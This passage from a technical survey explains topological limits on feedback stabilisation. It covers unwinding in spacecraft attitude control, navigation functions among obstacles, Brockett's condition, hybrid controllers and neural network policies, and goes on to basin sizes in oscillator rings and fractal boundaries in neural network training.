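θ″ + cθ′ + kθ = 0,

and every solution goes to θ = 0. But this is global stability on the plane, not on the cylinder of real states, so the body unwinds, like the pendulum with the trained controller of Ledesma Martin and Pauli.

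Suppose the body is at rest in its goal position but has made two full turns since the count began, so the controller records its angle as 4π. No action is needed, yet the controller turns the body back through at least two full turns before it comes to rest where it started. With k = 1 and c = 2, the angle is θ = 4π(1 + t)e^(−t). After about 1.7 units of time, the body has made one full turn and is back in the goal position, but it is still rotating at about 3.9 radians per unit time and continues into a second turn. With weaker damping, it also overshoots at the end.

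To prevent unwinding, the torque must be the same at θ and at θ + 2π. Always recording the angle between −π and π ensures this, but the torque then jumps at the position opposite the goal. The rule u = −k sin θ − cω has no jump, but it also lets the body rest at θ = π. By the theorem, every continuous rule without unwinding fails to bring the body to rest at the goal from some starting state.

Spacecraft are harder to check because engineers often store an orientation as a *unit quaternion*, four numbers (q₀, q₁, q₂, q₃) whose squares add up to 1. A rotation through an angle α has q₀ = cos(α/2). A full turn therefore takes q₀ from 1 to −1, and q and −q describe the same orientation. A typical controller steers towards (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes (−1, 0, 0, 0) a second, unstable equilibrium. If the stored quaternion starts near this second equilibrium, the spacecraft is almost in the goal orientation,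 but the controller rotates the spacecraft through nearly 360 degrees to reach it.

Mortensen in 1968 and Salehi and Ryan in 1985 claimed that their controllers were globally asymptotically stable on the space of quaternions and angular velocities. This cannot be right, because that space is a vector bundle over a closed manifold, the unit sphere in four dimensions. Bhat and Bernstein found the second equilibrium in each design. Joshi, Kelkar and Wen (1995) knew of the second equilibrium in their own design but argued that it was harmless because both quaternions describe the goal orientation. The argument fails because of unwinding, in which a spacecraft that starts arbitrarily close to the goal orientation can turn far away from it, so that orientation is not stable. In orbit, the extra turn uses fuel and can set off vibrations. Wen had already recognised the problem in a 1991 paper with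 Kreutz-Delgado.

### Obstacles and the number of saddles

Obstacles can prevent global stability even in a system without rotation. A robot that moves in a flat room has a contractible state space if the room is empty, but each pillar makes a hole in that space. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (Koditschek, 1987) used topology to study what a robot can achieve by moving downhill on an artificial landscape. *Exact robot navigation using cost functions* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1988) then constructed suitable landscapes, called *navigation functions*, for a ball-shaped workspace with any number of separate ball-shaped obstacles.

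A navigation function is smooth and takes values between 0 and 1. Its only minimum is at the goal, and it equals 1 exactly on the walls and the obstacles, so a robot that moves downhill never hits them. At each of its critical points, where the slope is zero, the matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue. If g is the goal and q the robot's position, Rimon and Koditschek's function is

|q − g|² / (|q − g|^(2k) + β(q))^(1/k).

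The function β is a product with one factor for the outer wall and one for each obstacle. It is zero on their surfaces and positive in the free space. They proved that every sufficiently large whole number k works. Away from the goal, the slope can be zero only where 2kβ = |q − g||∇β|. The right-hand side is bounded, so when k is large, β must be small at these points, and the unwanted critical points therefore lie close to the obstacles. At such a point, moving parallel to the obstacle's surface leads downhill, so the point is not a minimum.

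These critical points are unavoidable, and one can count them with the *Euler characteristic*. To compute it for a flat region, one cuts the region into triangles and takes the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles. Every way of cutting the region gives the same result. For a disc it is 1, as a single triangle shows (3 − 3 + 1). Removing a triangle but keeping its edges makes a hole and lowers the number by 1, so a disc with M holes has Euler characteristic 1 − M.

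Now flood the landscape slowly from below. The Euler characteristic of the flooded region changes only when the water level passes a critical point:

- At a minimum a new pool appears, which adds 1.
- At a saddle a strip of water joins two stretches of shore, which subtracts 1.
- At a maximum the water closes over an island, which adds 1.

Once the water covers the whole room, the number of minima minus the number of saddles plus the number of maxima equals 1 − M. With a single minimum, the number of saddles is M plus the number of maxima, so there are at least M saddles.

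Steering by a continuous rule that doesn't follow a landscape has the same problem. The *index* of an equilibrium in the plane is the number of times the velocity arrow turns along a small loop around it. It is +1 at a stable point and −1 at an ordinary saddle. If the velocity points into the room along every wall and obstacle, then by the Poincaré–Hopf theorem the indices add up to 1 − M, where M is the number of obstacles. The goal contributes +1, so the other equilibria must contribute −M in total. They can merge into one complicated point, but they cannot all disappear. The controller in *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) has one unwanted equilibrium for each round obstacle, behind the obstacle as seen from the goal.

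Excluding part of a space can make global stability possible. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) considers directions on a sphere with forbidden zones, as for a telescope that must not point near the sun. Global stability is impossible on the whole sphere, but removing one zone leaves a space with the same topology as a plane, where it is possible. Removing a second zone leaves a ring, where it is impossible again.

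Trajectories that miss the goal need not lead to another equilibrium. Jongeneel and Moulay describe a flow on the sphere with stable equilibria at both poles and an unstable closed orbit along the equator. Treating opposite points of the sphere as the same point produces the projective plane and merges the poles into one stable equilibrium. The flow has no other equilibrium, but states on the equator circle forever, so finding no second equilibrium does not prove global stability.

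On the rotation group, every smooth function has at least four critical points. The Euler characteristic cannot show this, because it is 0 there. The bound comes from Lusternik–Schnirelmann theory, which counts the fewest open patches needed to cover a space when each patch can be shrunk to a point within the space. A smooth function on a closed manifold has at least that many critical points. The circle needs two patches and the rotation group needs four. Jongeneel and Moulay note that this is also the least number of local controllers a switching design needs for their basins to cover the space, if each controller stabilises a contractible set.

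The function q₁² + 2q₂² + 3q₃² on the unit quaternions has the same value at q and −q, so it is a function of the orientation. It has exactly four critical orientations: the goal, where it is 0, and the half-turns about three perpendicular axes, where it is 1, 2 and 3. A spacecraft whose torques come from this function, together with friction, can come to rest in any of these four orientations, but only the goal is stable.

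### What almost global stability leaves out

Almost global stability is the best a smooth rule can achieve for these systems. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) makes this point about robots among obstacles. Almost global stability is usually achievable if the motors can push in every direction. *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) observes that results of Stephen Smale guarantee that smooth navigation functions exist on any smooth manifold. The starting points that fail under such a function are the unwanted critical points and the points on paths that lead exactly into them, which together have zero volume.

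Trajectories that start near this set do reach the goal, but they can take a long time. Suppose a controlled pendulum obeys θ″ + 2θ′ + sin θ = 0, where θ is the angle from upright. The hanging position θ = π is then a saddle, and small deviations from it grow like e^(0.41t). A pendulum released at rest 0.001 radians from hanging takes about 11.5 units of time to get 0.1 radians away. In the same time, a pendulum released 1 radian from upright comes within 0.001 radians of the goal. If the starting angle is random, about one start in 3,000 is at least as slow as the first pendulum. Waiting another 5.6 units cuts that proportion by a factor of ten, but the proportion never reaches zero.

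Measurement errors do more damage, because they can expand the set of starts that never reach the goal from zero volume to positive volume. On the circle, let the rule be θ′ = −sin θ, and suppose the sensor reads θ + e instead of θ. Near the unstable equilibrium π, write θ = π + x. The velocity is then sin(x + e), which is zero if e = −x. An adversary who can falsify the reading by up to 0.01 radians can therefore keep the system from ever moving if it starts within 0.01 radians of π. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) cites a general theorem that, under continuous feedback on such spaces, arbitrarily small adversarial signals can make states other than the goal stable. Jongeneel and Moulay conclude that almost global stability is not robust.

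Random noise can have the opposite effect, since it also knocks the state off a saddle. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, adds noise through the controls and constructs simple feedback laws that make the goal stable and bring the state to it from every start with probability one. This does not contradict the theorem about basins, because the starting state no longer determines a single path, so the paths do not give a continuous contraction of the space. The method works among obstacles and on closed manifolds such as the sphere. But around a non-convex obstacle the system can be metastable, meaning it may stay near a wrong state for a long time before the noise moves it away.

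## 1983 to 2026: systems that can be steered but not by a continuous rule, and what works instead

A circle has no globally stable point because of its shape. Euclidean space has no such obstruction, and in the early 1980s control theorists often repeated a conjecture that any system there has a stabilising feedback rule if suitable controls can steer it between nearby states. Roger Brockett refuted the conjecture in 1983, as Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) recount in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*. Controls can steer his counterexample from any state to any other, but no continuous feedback rule makes the goal asymptotically stable, even from starting states very close to it.

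### Velocities that no control can produce

Brockett's system has a state (x, y, z), two controls u and v, and the equations

x′ = u,  y′ = v,  z′ = xv − yu.

The controls move x and y directly, and z changes only as a by-product. When (x, y) goes once anticlockwise round a closed loop, z rises by twice the area inside the loop, and a clockwise loop lowers it by the same amount. To get from (0, 0, 1) to the origin, for example, (x, y) can go once clockwise round a circle of radius 0.4 that passes through (0, 0). Similar manoeuvres connect any two states.

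But no control moves z alone, because the velocity (0, 0, e) requires u = v = 0, which makes z′ = 0 and therefore e = 0. Brockett proved that this rules out continuous stabilisation. He showed that, for any system x′ = f(x, u) in Euclidean space, if some continuous feedback makes a state asymptotically stable, then every sufficiently small velocity must equal f(x, u) for some state x and control u.

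With one state variable, Brockett's condition follows from the intermediate value theorem. Near a stable point the velocity is positive on the left and negative on the right, so in between it takes every small value. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* sketches Brockett's proof for more variables. The feedback turns the system into a flow x′ = F(x) with a Lyapunov function V. On the boundary of a region V ≤ c, F points inwards. If p is a small enough constant velocity, F − p also points inwards, so the flow of F − p maps the region into itself. By a fixed-point theorem, for every short time h this flow returns some point of the region to its starting position after time h. As h shrinks to zero, these points accumulate at a state where F − p = 0, so the system has velocity p there. The same argument works for every small p.

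Sontag compares Brockett's example with a shopping cart whose back wheels cannot slip sideways. If (x₁, x₂) is the cart's position and θ its heading, then

x₁′ = u₁ cos θ,  x₂′ = u₁ sin θ,  θ′ = u₂.

For headings near 0, the cart cannot move in the x₂ direction without also moving in the x₁ direction. If it is one metre to the side of its goal and facing the right way, it must turn and drive, or move back and forth like a car parallel parking. A change of variables turns these equations into Brockett's. The same failure occurs in every system x′ = G(x)u with fewer controls than state variables, provided the controls act in independent directions at the goal.

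### Sharper tests

A system can pass Brockett's test and still have no continuous stabilising feedback. Sontag gives the example z′ = z²u, where the state z is a point in the complex plane and the control u is a real number. It passes the test because every small velocity equals z²u for some small z and u, which can be found by taking a square root. The velocity is u at both z = 1 and z = −1, so to move the state towards the origin, u must be negative at 1 and positive at −1. A continuous feedback must therefore be zero somewhere on any path from 1 to −1 that avoids the origin, and a system that starts at that point stays there.

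In 1990 Jean-Michel Coron published a stronger necessary condition, which the system z′ = z²u fails. In the plane, one takes each closed loop of state–control pairs along which the velocity is never zero and counts how many full turns the velocity arrow makes. It must be possible to get 1, the index of a stable equilibrium, by adding and subtracting these counts. For z′ = z²u every count is even, because z² turns twice when z goes round the origin once. In higher dimensions, closed surfaces and their analogues replace the loops. Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, note that Brockett's condition is weaker than Coron's but easier to use. Neither condition is sufficient. In the plane, the system x′ = x passes both tests, although it has no control and every trajectory except the one at rest moves away from the origin.

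Abdol-Reza Mansouri extended Coron's test from points to smooth curves and surfaces in Euclidean space. Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's test to closed and bounded sets in any manifold, provided the set's Euler characteristic is not zero. For Brockett's example, their result rules out a stable sphere, disc or solid ball.

A circle has Euler characteristic 0, and continuous feedback can make one stable. The following rule simplifies an example of Mansouri's that Jongeneel and colleagues discuss. Choose a radius ρ, write r² = x² + y², and let

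u = yz − x(r² − ρ²),  v = −xz − y(r² − ρ²).

Brockett's equations then give r′ = −r(r² − ρ²) and z′ = −r²z. From any start off the z-axis, the system comes to rest on the circle of radius ρ around the origin, while from a start on the axis it never moves. Since ρ can be as small as we like, a continuous rule can bring the system as close to the origin as we like from almost every start, although it cannot make the origin stable. A smaller ρ makes convergence slower. Near the circle, z shrinks at the rate ρ², so with ρ = 0.1 it takes about 230 units of time to fall by a factor of ten.

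Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization*, found a test that also covers some sets with Euler characteristic 0. If two flows both make a set A stable, then just outside A one velocity field can be continuously deformed into the other without creating a zero. His example is the centre line of a Möbius band, with a control that can push the state only back and forth along one fixed direction at each point. Along the edge of a narrow strip around the centre line, this direction makes two full turns relative to the band, while the velocity of a flow heading straight for the centre line makes none. Neither field can therefore be deformed into the other without creating a zero, so no continuous feedback stabilises the centre line. The test is uninformative when the set is a circle that is a periodic orbit of both flows, in the same direction, because the deformation then exists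 whether the orbit attracts nearby states or repels them.

Some failures of Brockett's test are harmless. Suppose x′ = u and the control must have length exactly 1. The system fails the test because it has no small velocities, but the rule u = −x/|x| drives every state straight to the origin in finite time and jumps only at the origin. Jongeneel and colleagues therefore propose a test that requires only that the velocities available near the goal cover every direction, whatever their speed. The system with controls of length 1 passes. Brockett's example fails because none of its velocities points along (0, 0, 1), so allowing a jump at the goal does not help.

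### Keeping a system inside a safe set

Engineers often want a controller to keep a system within a set of safe states, whether or not it reaches a particular goal. A *control barrier function* is a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At every safe state, some control must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the controller always uses such a control, the maximum rate at which h can fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so the state never leaves the set.

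De Sa and Ames (2026) extend Brockett's argument in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*. If a continuous velocity field points inwards everywhere on the boundary of a bounded set with nonzero Euler characteristic, the field is zero somewhere inside. This remains true after subtracting any small field, so for every small field, the set must contain a state where the system can match that field's velocity.

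One of their examples is a satellite whose controls set its rate of turn about two of its three axes. No control produces a slow turn about the third axis. If the safe set is all orientations within 30 degrees of a target, no continuous controller can push the satellite inwards everywhere on the boundary. In this model, a satellite that does nothing stays where it is and so remains safe, but nothing brings it back if a disturbance knocks it across the boundary.

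A control barrier function can also exist when no continuous controller satisfies it. Consider x′ = x + u in the plane, where u has length 1 and the safe set is the disc |x| ≤ 1. On the rim the state drifts outwards at speed 1, and only u = −x cancels the drift. A continuous rule that kept the disc safe would send each point of the disc to a point on the rim, and each rim point to the opposite one. Reversing its sign would give a continuous map from the disc to its rim that leaves every rim point fixed, and no such map exists. Jongeneel and colleagues point out that u = −x/|x|, which jumps only at the centre, keeps the disc safe and draws every state inside it to the centre.

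### Adding a clock

Feedback can avoid Brockett's condition if it depends on time as well as on the state. When the control is periodic in time, the fixed-point argument yields a trajectory that returns to its start after each period, rather than a state of rest. In Brockett's example, such a trajectory can cancel a small steady drift in z by going round a loop of the right area once per period. In 1992 Coron proved that smooth time-varying feedback can stabilise a point for a broad class of systems that stay still when the controls are zero.

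Brockett's example shows how this works. Let Z = (z + xy)/2, so that Z′ = xv, and write g = y² + Z² and w = x − g cos t. One suitable rule is

u = −w − g sin t,  v = −(y + xZ)(1 − 2w cos t).

The function V = (w² + y² + Z²)/2 then changes at the rate −w² − v². Away from the origin, V could stop decreasing only if w and v stayed at zero. In that case y and Z would be constant and x would equal g cos t, but v would then stay at zero only if y = Z = 0. The system therefore converges to the origin from every starting state, but very slowly, because the oscillation in x shrinks as the state nears the origin. Once Z is small, it falls at an average rate of about Z⁵/4, so going from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 10,000 units of time.

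Letting the rule vary with time does not help with the pendulum or the spacecraft, because the obstacle there is the shape of the state space. Suppose a continuous rule that varied periodically with time made the goal stable and brought every starting state to it. The trajectories that begin at time zero would contract the space of positions to a point, just as they would under a rule that did not depend on time.

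### Letting the control jump

Sontag illustrates the need for discontinuous rules with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. The dog must pass the obstacle on the left or on the right, so any rule that sets its direction at each position must change abruptly somewhere.

If the rule jumps, the equation of motion may have no solution. For example, if x′ = −1 for x ≥ 0 and x′ = 1 for x < 0, no trajectory can start at 0. In 1997 Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin avoided this problem by sampling. Their controller measures the state, computes a control and holds it until the next measurement. Suppose that from every start some control signal brings the state to the goal, without a large detour if the start is close. They proved that some feedback rule, possibly discontinuous, then brings the state as near to the goal as we like if the sampling is fast enough. For z′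 = z²u, one such rule is u = −1 to the right of the vertical axis, u = 1 to the left, and either value on the axis.

Measurement errors can trap such a controller at the jump. Suppose the dog runs sideways at speed 1, away from the centre line of the obstacle, and misjudges its sideways position by up to 0.1. If it makes a new decision every 0.01 units of time, unlucky errors can turn it back whenever it leaves the centre line, so it never gets away. If it keeps to each decision for more than 0.2 units of time, even a wrong decision takes it more than 0.1 from the line, where it can no longer mistake which side it is on. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag prove a general result of this kind in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization*, for systems in which the controls enter linearly. The sampling must be fast enough to follow the system, but the interval between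 samples must be long compared with the size of the errors.

Without such a minimum interval, a discontinuous rule has little advantage over a continuous one. Sontag reports that if the controls enter the equations linearly and a discontinuous rule tolerates small errors at arbitrarily fast sampling, then some rule that is continuous everywhere except perhaps at the goal also works. No such rule exists for z′ = z²u, so its controller has to wait between decisions or remember earlier ones if it is to tolerate small errors.

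### Memory that switches

A controller with memory can keep to a decision until there is a clear reason to change it. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking* (Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, 2010) uses hysteresis to control the orientation of a rigid body. The controller is *hybrid* because part of its state changes continuously and part jumps.

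The unit quaternions q and −q describe the same orientation, and q₀ = cos(α/2) when the body is turned through an angle α from the goal. Let ε be the vector of the other three components, and suppose first that the controller sets the angular velocity directly. The continuous rule −ε unwinds. The rule that uses −ε when q₀ ≥ 0 and +ε when q₀ < 0 always takes the shorter way round, but it jumps when the body is half a turn from the goal. Mayhew and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small measurement noise can then hold the body near the half-turn for ever by reversing the apparent sign of q₀ whenever q₀ is close to zero.

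Their hybrid controller stores a number h, equal to 1 or −1, and has a fixed threshold δ between 0 and 1. It repeats these steps:

1. Measure q and compute hq₀.
2. If hq₀ is above −δ, keep h as it is.
3. Otherwise, set h to the sign of q₀.
4. Turn the body with angular velocity −hε.

The function V = 2(1 − hq₀) decreases at the rate |ε|² between switches and drops by at least 4δ at a switch. Without noise, the controller switches at most once, because hq₀ is at least δ after the switch and only increases from then on. Errors in q₀ smaller than δ cannot undo the switch. When the controller sets a torque instead, a fast-spinning body can cause several switches before damping slows it down, but the number is always finite.

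The drawback is that the body sometimes turns the longer way. With δ = 0.45, it may turn through about 233 degrees when 127 would be enough. A smaller δ reduces this extra rotation but makes the controller less tolerant of noise. At δ = 0 the controller becomes the rule that jumps, and at δ ≥ 1 it never switches and so unwinds.

In the conference paper *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel simulated a body that starts half a turn from its goal, with random noise in the measured quaternion. The controller with δ = 0 lagged about five seconds behind the one with δ = 0.45 and used more energy, because it kept switching between the two directions of rotation. The body still left its starting orientation eventually, because random noise, unlike noise chosen by an adversary, does not push it back every time.

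The theorem about basins does not apply here, because h jumps and two neighbouring starts can turn in opposite directions.

### Memory that changes continuously

Continuous memory does not have this advantage, because Bhat and Bernstein's theorem covers it too. In their proof, the controller starts with the same memory contents at every position. This assumes that position and memory contents can be chosen independently, like the angle and height of a point on a cylinder. Belabbas and Ko (2024), in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*, observe that a designer could also combine position and memory in a twisted way, as in a Möbius strip, where going once round the circle reverses the height. In some twisted spaces, no continuous rule assigns starting memory contents to every position, so Bhat and Bernstein's proof fails. Belabbas and Ko prove by other means that, with or without a twist,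 continuous memory still allows global stabilisation only if the space of positions is contractible.

A twist might still reduce the number of exceptions. Suppose we want convergence from every combination of position and memory contents except one. Belabbas and Ko prove that this is impossible on a closed manifold without a twist. With one, the shape of the combined space may allow it. For example, attaching a circle of memory values to each direction on a sphere can produce a three-dimensional sphere. Removing one point from that leaves a copy of Euclidean space, where global stability is possible. Every direction would then have some memory value from which the controller succeeds. But choosing such a value continuously for all directions would again contract the sphere, which is impossible, so the choice of initial memory must jump somewhere. Belabbas and Ko give only necessary conditions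 and do not construct a twisted controller.

### Neural networks as controllers

A standard neural network is built from sums, products and continuous activation functions, so its output varies continuously with its input. If a trained network computes its action from the current state alone, all the obstructions to continuous feedback apply to it, whatever its size, training data or reward. Some of these obstructions can be checked before training starts. Kvalheim and Koditschek offer their tests partly to avoid computer searches for certificates that cannot exist, and de Sa and Ames intend their results on barrier functions to be used the same way.

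For a body that rotates, the outcome depends on what the network receives as input and how it produces an action:

| Design of the policy | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Continuous function of the true orientation and velocity | Fails from some starts |
| Continuous function of an angle that counts full turns | Can unwind |
| Continuous function of an angle recorded between −π and π | Usually jumps opposite the goal, where noise can trap it |
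| Recurrent network with continuous memory | Fails from some starts |
| Picks the best-scoring action from a finite list | Jumps where the best action changes |
| Stored choice of direction with a switching threshold | Can succeed from every start and tolerate noise |

The obstruction remains when a policy updates its action only at discrete times. Suppose a continuous policy measures the state at regular intervals, holds its action constant in between, and brings every starting state on a closed manifold to one stable point. After enough steps, every state would be inside a small ball around that point. Each step moves the states continuously, so the steps together would continuously shrink the whole manifold into the ball, and hence to a point, which is impossible.

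How much this matters in practice depends on sensor noise. On the circle, the rule θ′ = −tanh(k sin θ) with a large k approximates a network that has learned a very sharp change of direction. A state that starts one millionth of a radian from the unstable point θ = π takes about 11.5 units of time to get 0.1 radians away if k = 1, but only about 0.19 if k = 100. With accurate sensors and random starts, a sharp enough policy therefore loses almost no time. But with k = 100 the action switches from nearly full speed one way to nearly full speed the other within a few hundredths of a radian, so larger sensor errors make the policy dither much like the dog.

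Hysteresis can be used however the individual controllers were designed. For example, one network could learn to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, each from a region that extends some way past the centre line. The system stores which network is in use and switches only when the state is about to leave that network's region. The overlap between the regions has to be wider than the sensor errors.

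Parking a cart requires a different remedy, because the difficulty is at the goal itself. A network that receives only the position and heading cannot make the exact parking position asymptotically stable, even for starts a few centimetres away. It may still park close enough, as the rule with the small circle does for Brockett's system. To do better, the policy needs a clock, a jump or a record of which part of the manoeuvre it is in.

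## 2006 to 2024: how much of a high-dimensional space a stable state attracts

A topological obstruction shows that some starting points must fail, but not how many. On the circle, a good rule fails from only one starting point. A system with many variables and several stable states can fail from far more, since each stable state may attract only a small share of the space. Lyapunov's second method gives a poor estimate of that share in many dimensions, because the region it certifies around the goal usually covers almost none of the space.

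### A ball inside a cube

Suppose that each of n variables ranges from −1 to 1, so that the state space is a cube, and that every start within distance 1 of the centre provably returns to the centre. This ball touches every face of the cube. For even n, it fills a share π^(n/2) / (2^n (n/2)!) of the cube:

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | about 1 in 40 million |
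| 100 | about 2 in 10^70 |

The ball contains only points whose squared coordinates add up to at most 1. The square of a random coordinate averages 1/3, so in 100 dimensions the squares add up to about 33, and a typical point lies about 5.8 from the centre. Even a proof for a ball of twice the radius would cover at most about 2 parts in 10^40.

The basin may still be large. If every variable obeys x′ = −x, the whole cube converges, and the certificate for the ball is correct but leaves nearly all starting points undecided. The certificate for the trained pendulum controller covered almost a quarter of the training square, but a pendulum has only two state variables.

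### Thirty-nine stable patterns on one ring

The best-studied test case is a ring of n identical oscillators. Each has a phase θᵢ, an angle that gives its position in its cycle, and responds only to its two neighbours. In a frame that turns at the oscillators' common frequency, the equations are

θᵢ′ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

This is a gradient flow, and the state with all phases equal is stable. But the phases can also rise by the same amount, 2πq/n, from each oscillator to the next, so that they make q full turns around the ring. The pulls from the two neighbours then cancel. Near such a *twisted state*, the linearised equations are those of the synchronised state multiplied by cos(2πq/n), so small disturbances of the pattern die out if neighbours are less than a quarter turn apart. With 80 oscillators, this holds for every q from −19 to 19, which gives 39 stable patterns. (Turning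 all the oscillators by the same angle preserves the pattern, so each attractor is a closed loop of states.)

In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan measured the basins by drawing all the starting phases at random, running the equations and counting how often each pattern appeared. The shares followed a bell curve, e^(−kq²). Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later measured the basins locally, using the distance from each pattern to the nearest saddle on the edge of its basin. They treated the basin as a cube of that size and got a different law, e^(−4|q|). There was reason to doubt the first result because a grid with only ten points in each direction would need 10^80 starts, far more than anyone can run, and the second because nobody knew whether the basins looked like cubes.

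Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, settled the question in favour of the bell curve. For a ring of 83 oscillators, they moved away from each stable pattern in 1,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which they first left its basin. They also drew up to ten million random starts and recorded how far each was from the pattern it eventually reached. The two sets of distances hardly overlapped. Cubes based on the first set, for all 41 stable patterns together, fill at most one part in 10^34 of the space. Nearly all of a basin therefore lies beyond the point where a straight line from the pattern first leaves it, and such lines often re-enter the same basin further out. They compare the basin to an octopus, with a small head around the pattern and nearly all its volume in long tentacles.

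Zhang and Strogatz also give a counting argument for why such basins should be common. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the space in each direction, it would take at least 2^80 basins, or about 10^24, to fill the space for 80 oscillators. The ring has only 39 stable patterns, so at least some basins must extend much further. Large basins need not have tentacles, since a single attractor's basin can fill the whole space, but they expect tentacles in most high-dimensional systems with a modest number of attractors.

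In *The tentacles landscape*, Groisman (2026) proved that this picture holds for a modified ring. He replaced the sine with a function that increases throughout the interval from −π to π. The largest phase gap between neighbours then never grows, so no gap passes half a turn and the number of turns around the ring stays constant. The basin of pattern q is therefore the set of starting states whose phases make q turns. For a random starting state, this number is a sum of independent random gaps, rounded to a whole number, which explains the bell curve. For large n, pattern q attracts a share of about √(6/(πn)) e^(−6q²/n) of all starting states.

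With 80 oscillators, the synchronised state attracts about 15% of starting points. Its basin includes every point within π/√2 (about 2.2) of a synchronised state, but these points make up less than one part in 10^62 of the space. The shortest line from a synchronised state to a random starting point crosses 20 basin boundaries on average.

With the original sine coupling, the number of turns can change early in a run. Groisman, De Vita and colleagues argue in *The size of the sync basin resolved* (2025) that the number settles after a time proportional to log n, before distant oscillators have influenced one another, so its distribution is still a bell curve. Groisman describes that argument as partially rigorous, and it is still open which of his geometric results hold for the sine.

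### Estimating a basin by sampling

Random sampling worked on the ring where the local method failed. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, had already proposed measuring a state's stability by the volume of its basin. *Basin stability* is the probability that a system returns to the desired state from a starting point drawn at random from a chosen distribution. One estimates it by simulating the system from many such points and counting how often it returns.

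Each run either returns or does not, so if the true probability is p, the standard error after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N), which does not depend on the number of dimensions. On the ring of 83, about one start in 3,000 leads to the pattern with q = 6, and a million runs measure that share to within 5 or 6% of its value. Rarer outcomes are harder to measure, and ten million runs found no pattern with |q| above 8, although the patterns are stable up to |q| = 20.

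If every run returns, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too optimistic. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) corrects for this by adding one imaginary run that counts as half a success and half a failure. Another approach is to bound the failure rate directly. If a fraction f of starts fails, the chance that 500 runs all succeed is (1 − f)^500, which is about 5% for f = 0.6%. So if all 500 runs succeed, the failure rate is at most about 0.6% at 95% confidence. For N runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/N, so it takes about three million such runs to show that fewer than one start in a million fails.

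The bound applies only to the distribution from which the starting states were drawn. Suppose we synchronise all 80 oscillators on Groisman's ring and then move one of them by any angle less than half a turn. The gaps on its two sides change by opposite amounts, so the number of turns stays at zero and the ring returns to synchrony however many times we repeat the test. But if we draw all 80 phases at random, about 85% of runs end in another pattern. *Network-induced multistability* (2018) also points out that sampling, unlike a Lyapunov function, is not sensitive to worst cases.

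Simulation errors can matter too, especially if the boundary between basins is *fractal*, meaning that magnifying it keeps revealing new detail. *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators* (2026) finds that boundaries on the ring of 80 become increasingly fractal as a lag in the coupling grows. According to *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016), sampling still gives meaningful estimates for fractal boundaries but reaches its limits with *riddled* basins. In a riddled basin, every neighbourhood of every point contains a positive volume of starts that go elsewhere, so the smallest rounding error can change the outcome. Fractal-like structure can also be an artefact. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on packings of soft spheres, in which standard optimisers created such structure by assigning starts to the wrong basins.

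### Fractal boundaries in training

Neural network training also has fractal boundaries. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a small network with 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 units. Each of the two layers of weights had its own learning rate, the step size of gradient descent. He kept the data and starting weights fixed and recorded whether training converged or diverged for each pair of learning rates on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. He then zoomed in on the boundary about fifty times, doubling the magnification each time, and found fine detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that his estimates of the boundary's fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

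Sohl-Dickstein compares training to repeating the step z → z² + c, which produces the best-known fractals. The Mandelbrot set shows which values of c keep z bounded from a fixed starting point, while a Julia set shows which starting points stay bounded for a fixed c. A basin of attraction resembles a Julia set, but five of his six experiments resemble the Mandelbrot set because they vary only the learning rates. The sixth varies the average of the starting weights together with one learning rate. The experiments therefore mainly show that training is sensitive to its settings, and do not show how the starting weights divide among the possible outcomes.

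They also depend on finite steps, because the loss never rises under gradient flow. A run counted as converged if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below the initial loss, so it may not have found a good minimum. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is so small that only the output layer trains and the problem reduces to linear regression.

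Fractal boundaries can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple losses, and the boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough that the loss no longer curved upwards everywhere. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* describes fractal-like boundaries for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most large language models.

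### Extra dimensions can remove traps

More dimensions can also make convergence easier. On the line, with the tilted double well (x² − 1)²/4 + 0.1x, every starting point above roughly x = 0.10 ends in the worse valley. If we add a second variable and use the loss (x² + y² − 1)²/4 + 0.1x, the bottom of that valley, near x = 0.95, becomes a saddle, because the loss curves upwards along x but downwards along y. Every starting point in the plane then leads to the better valley, except those on the half-line y = 0, x ≥ 0.10. Extra weights can help a neural network in a similar way.

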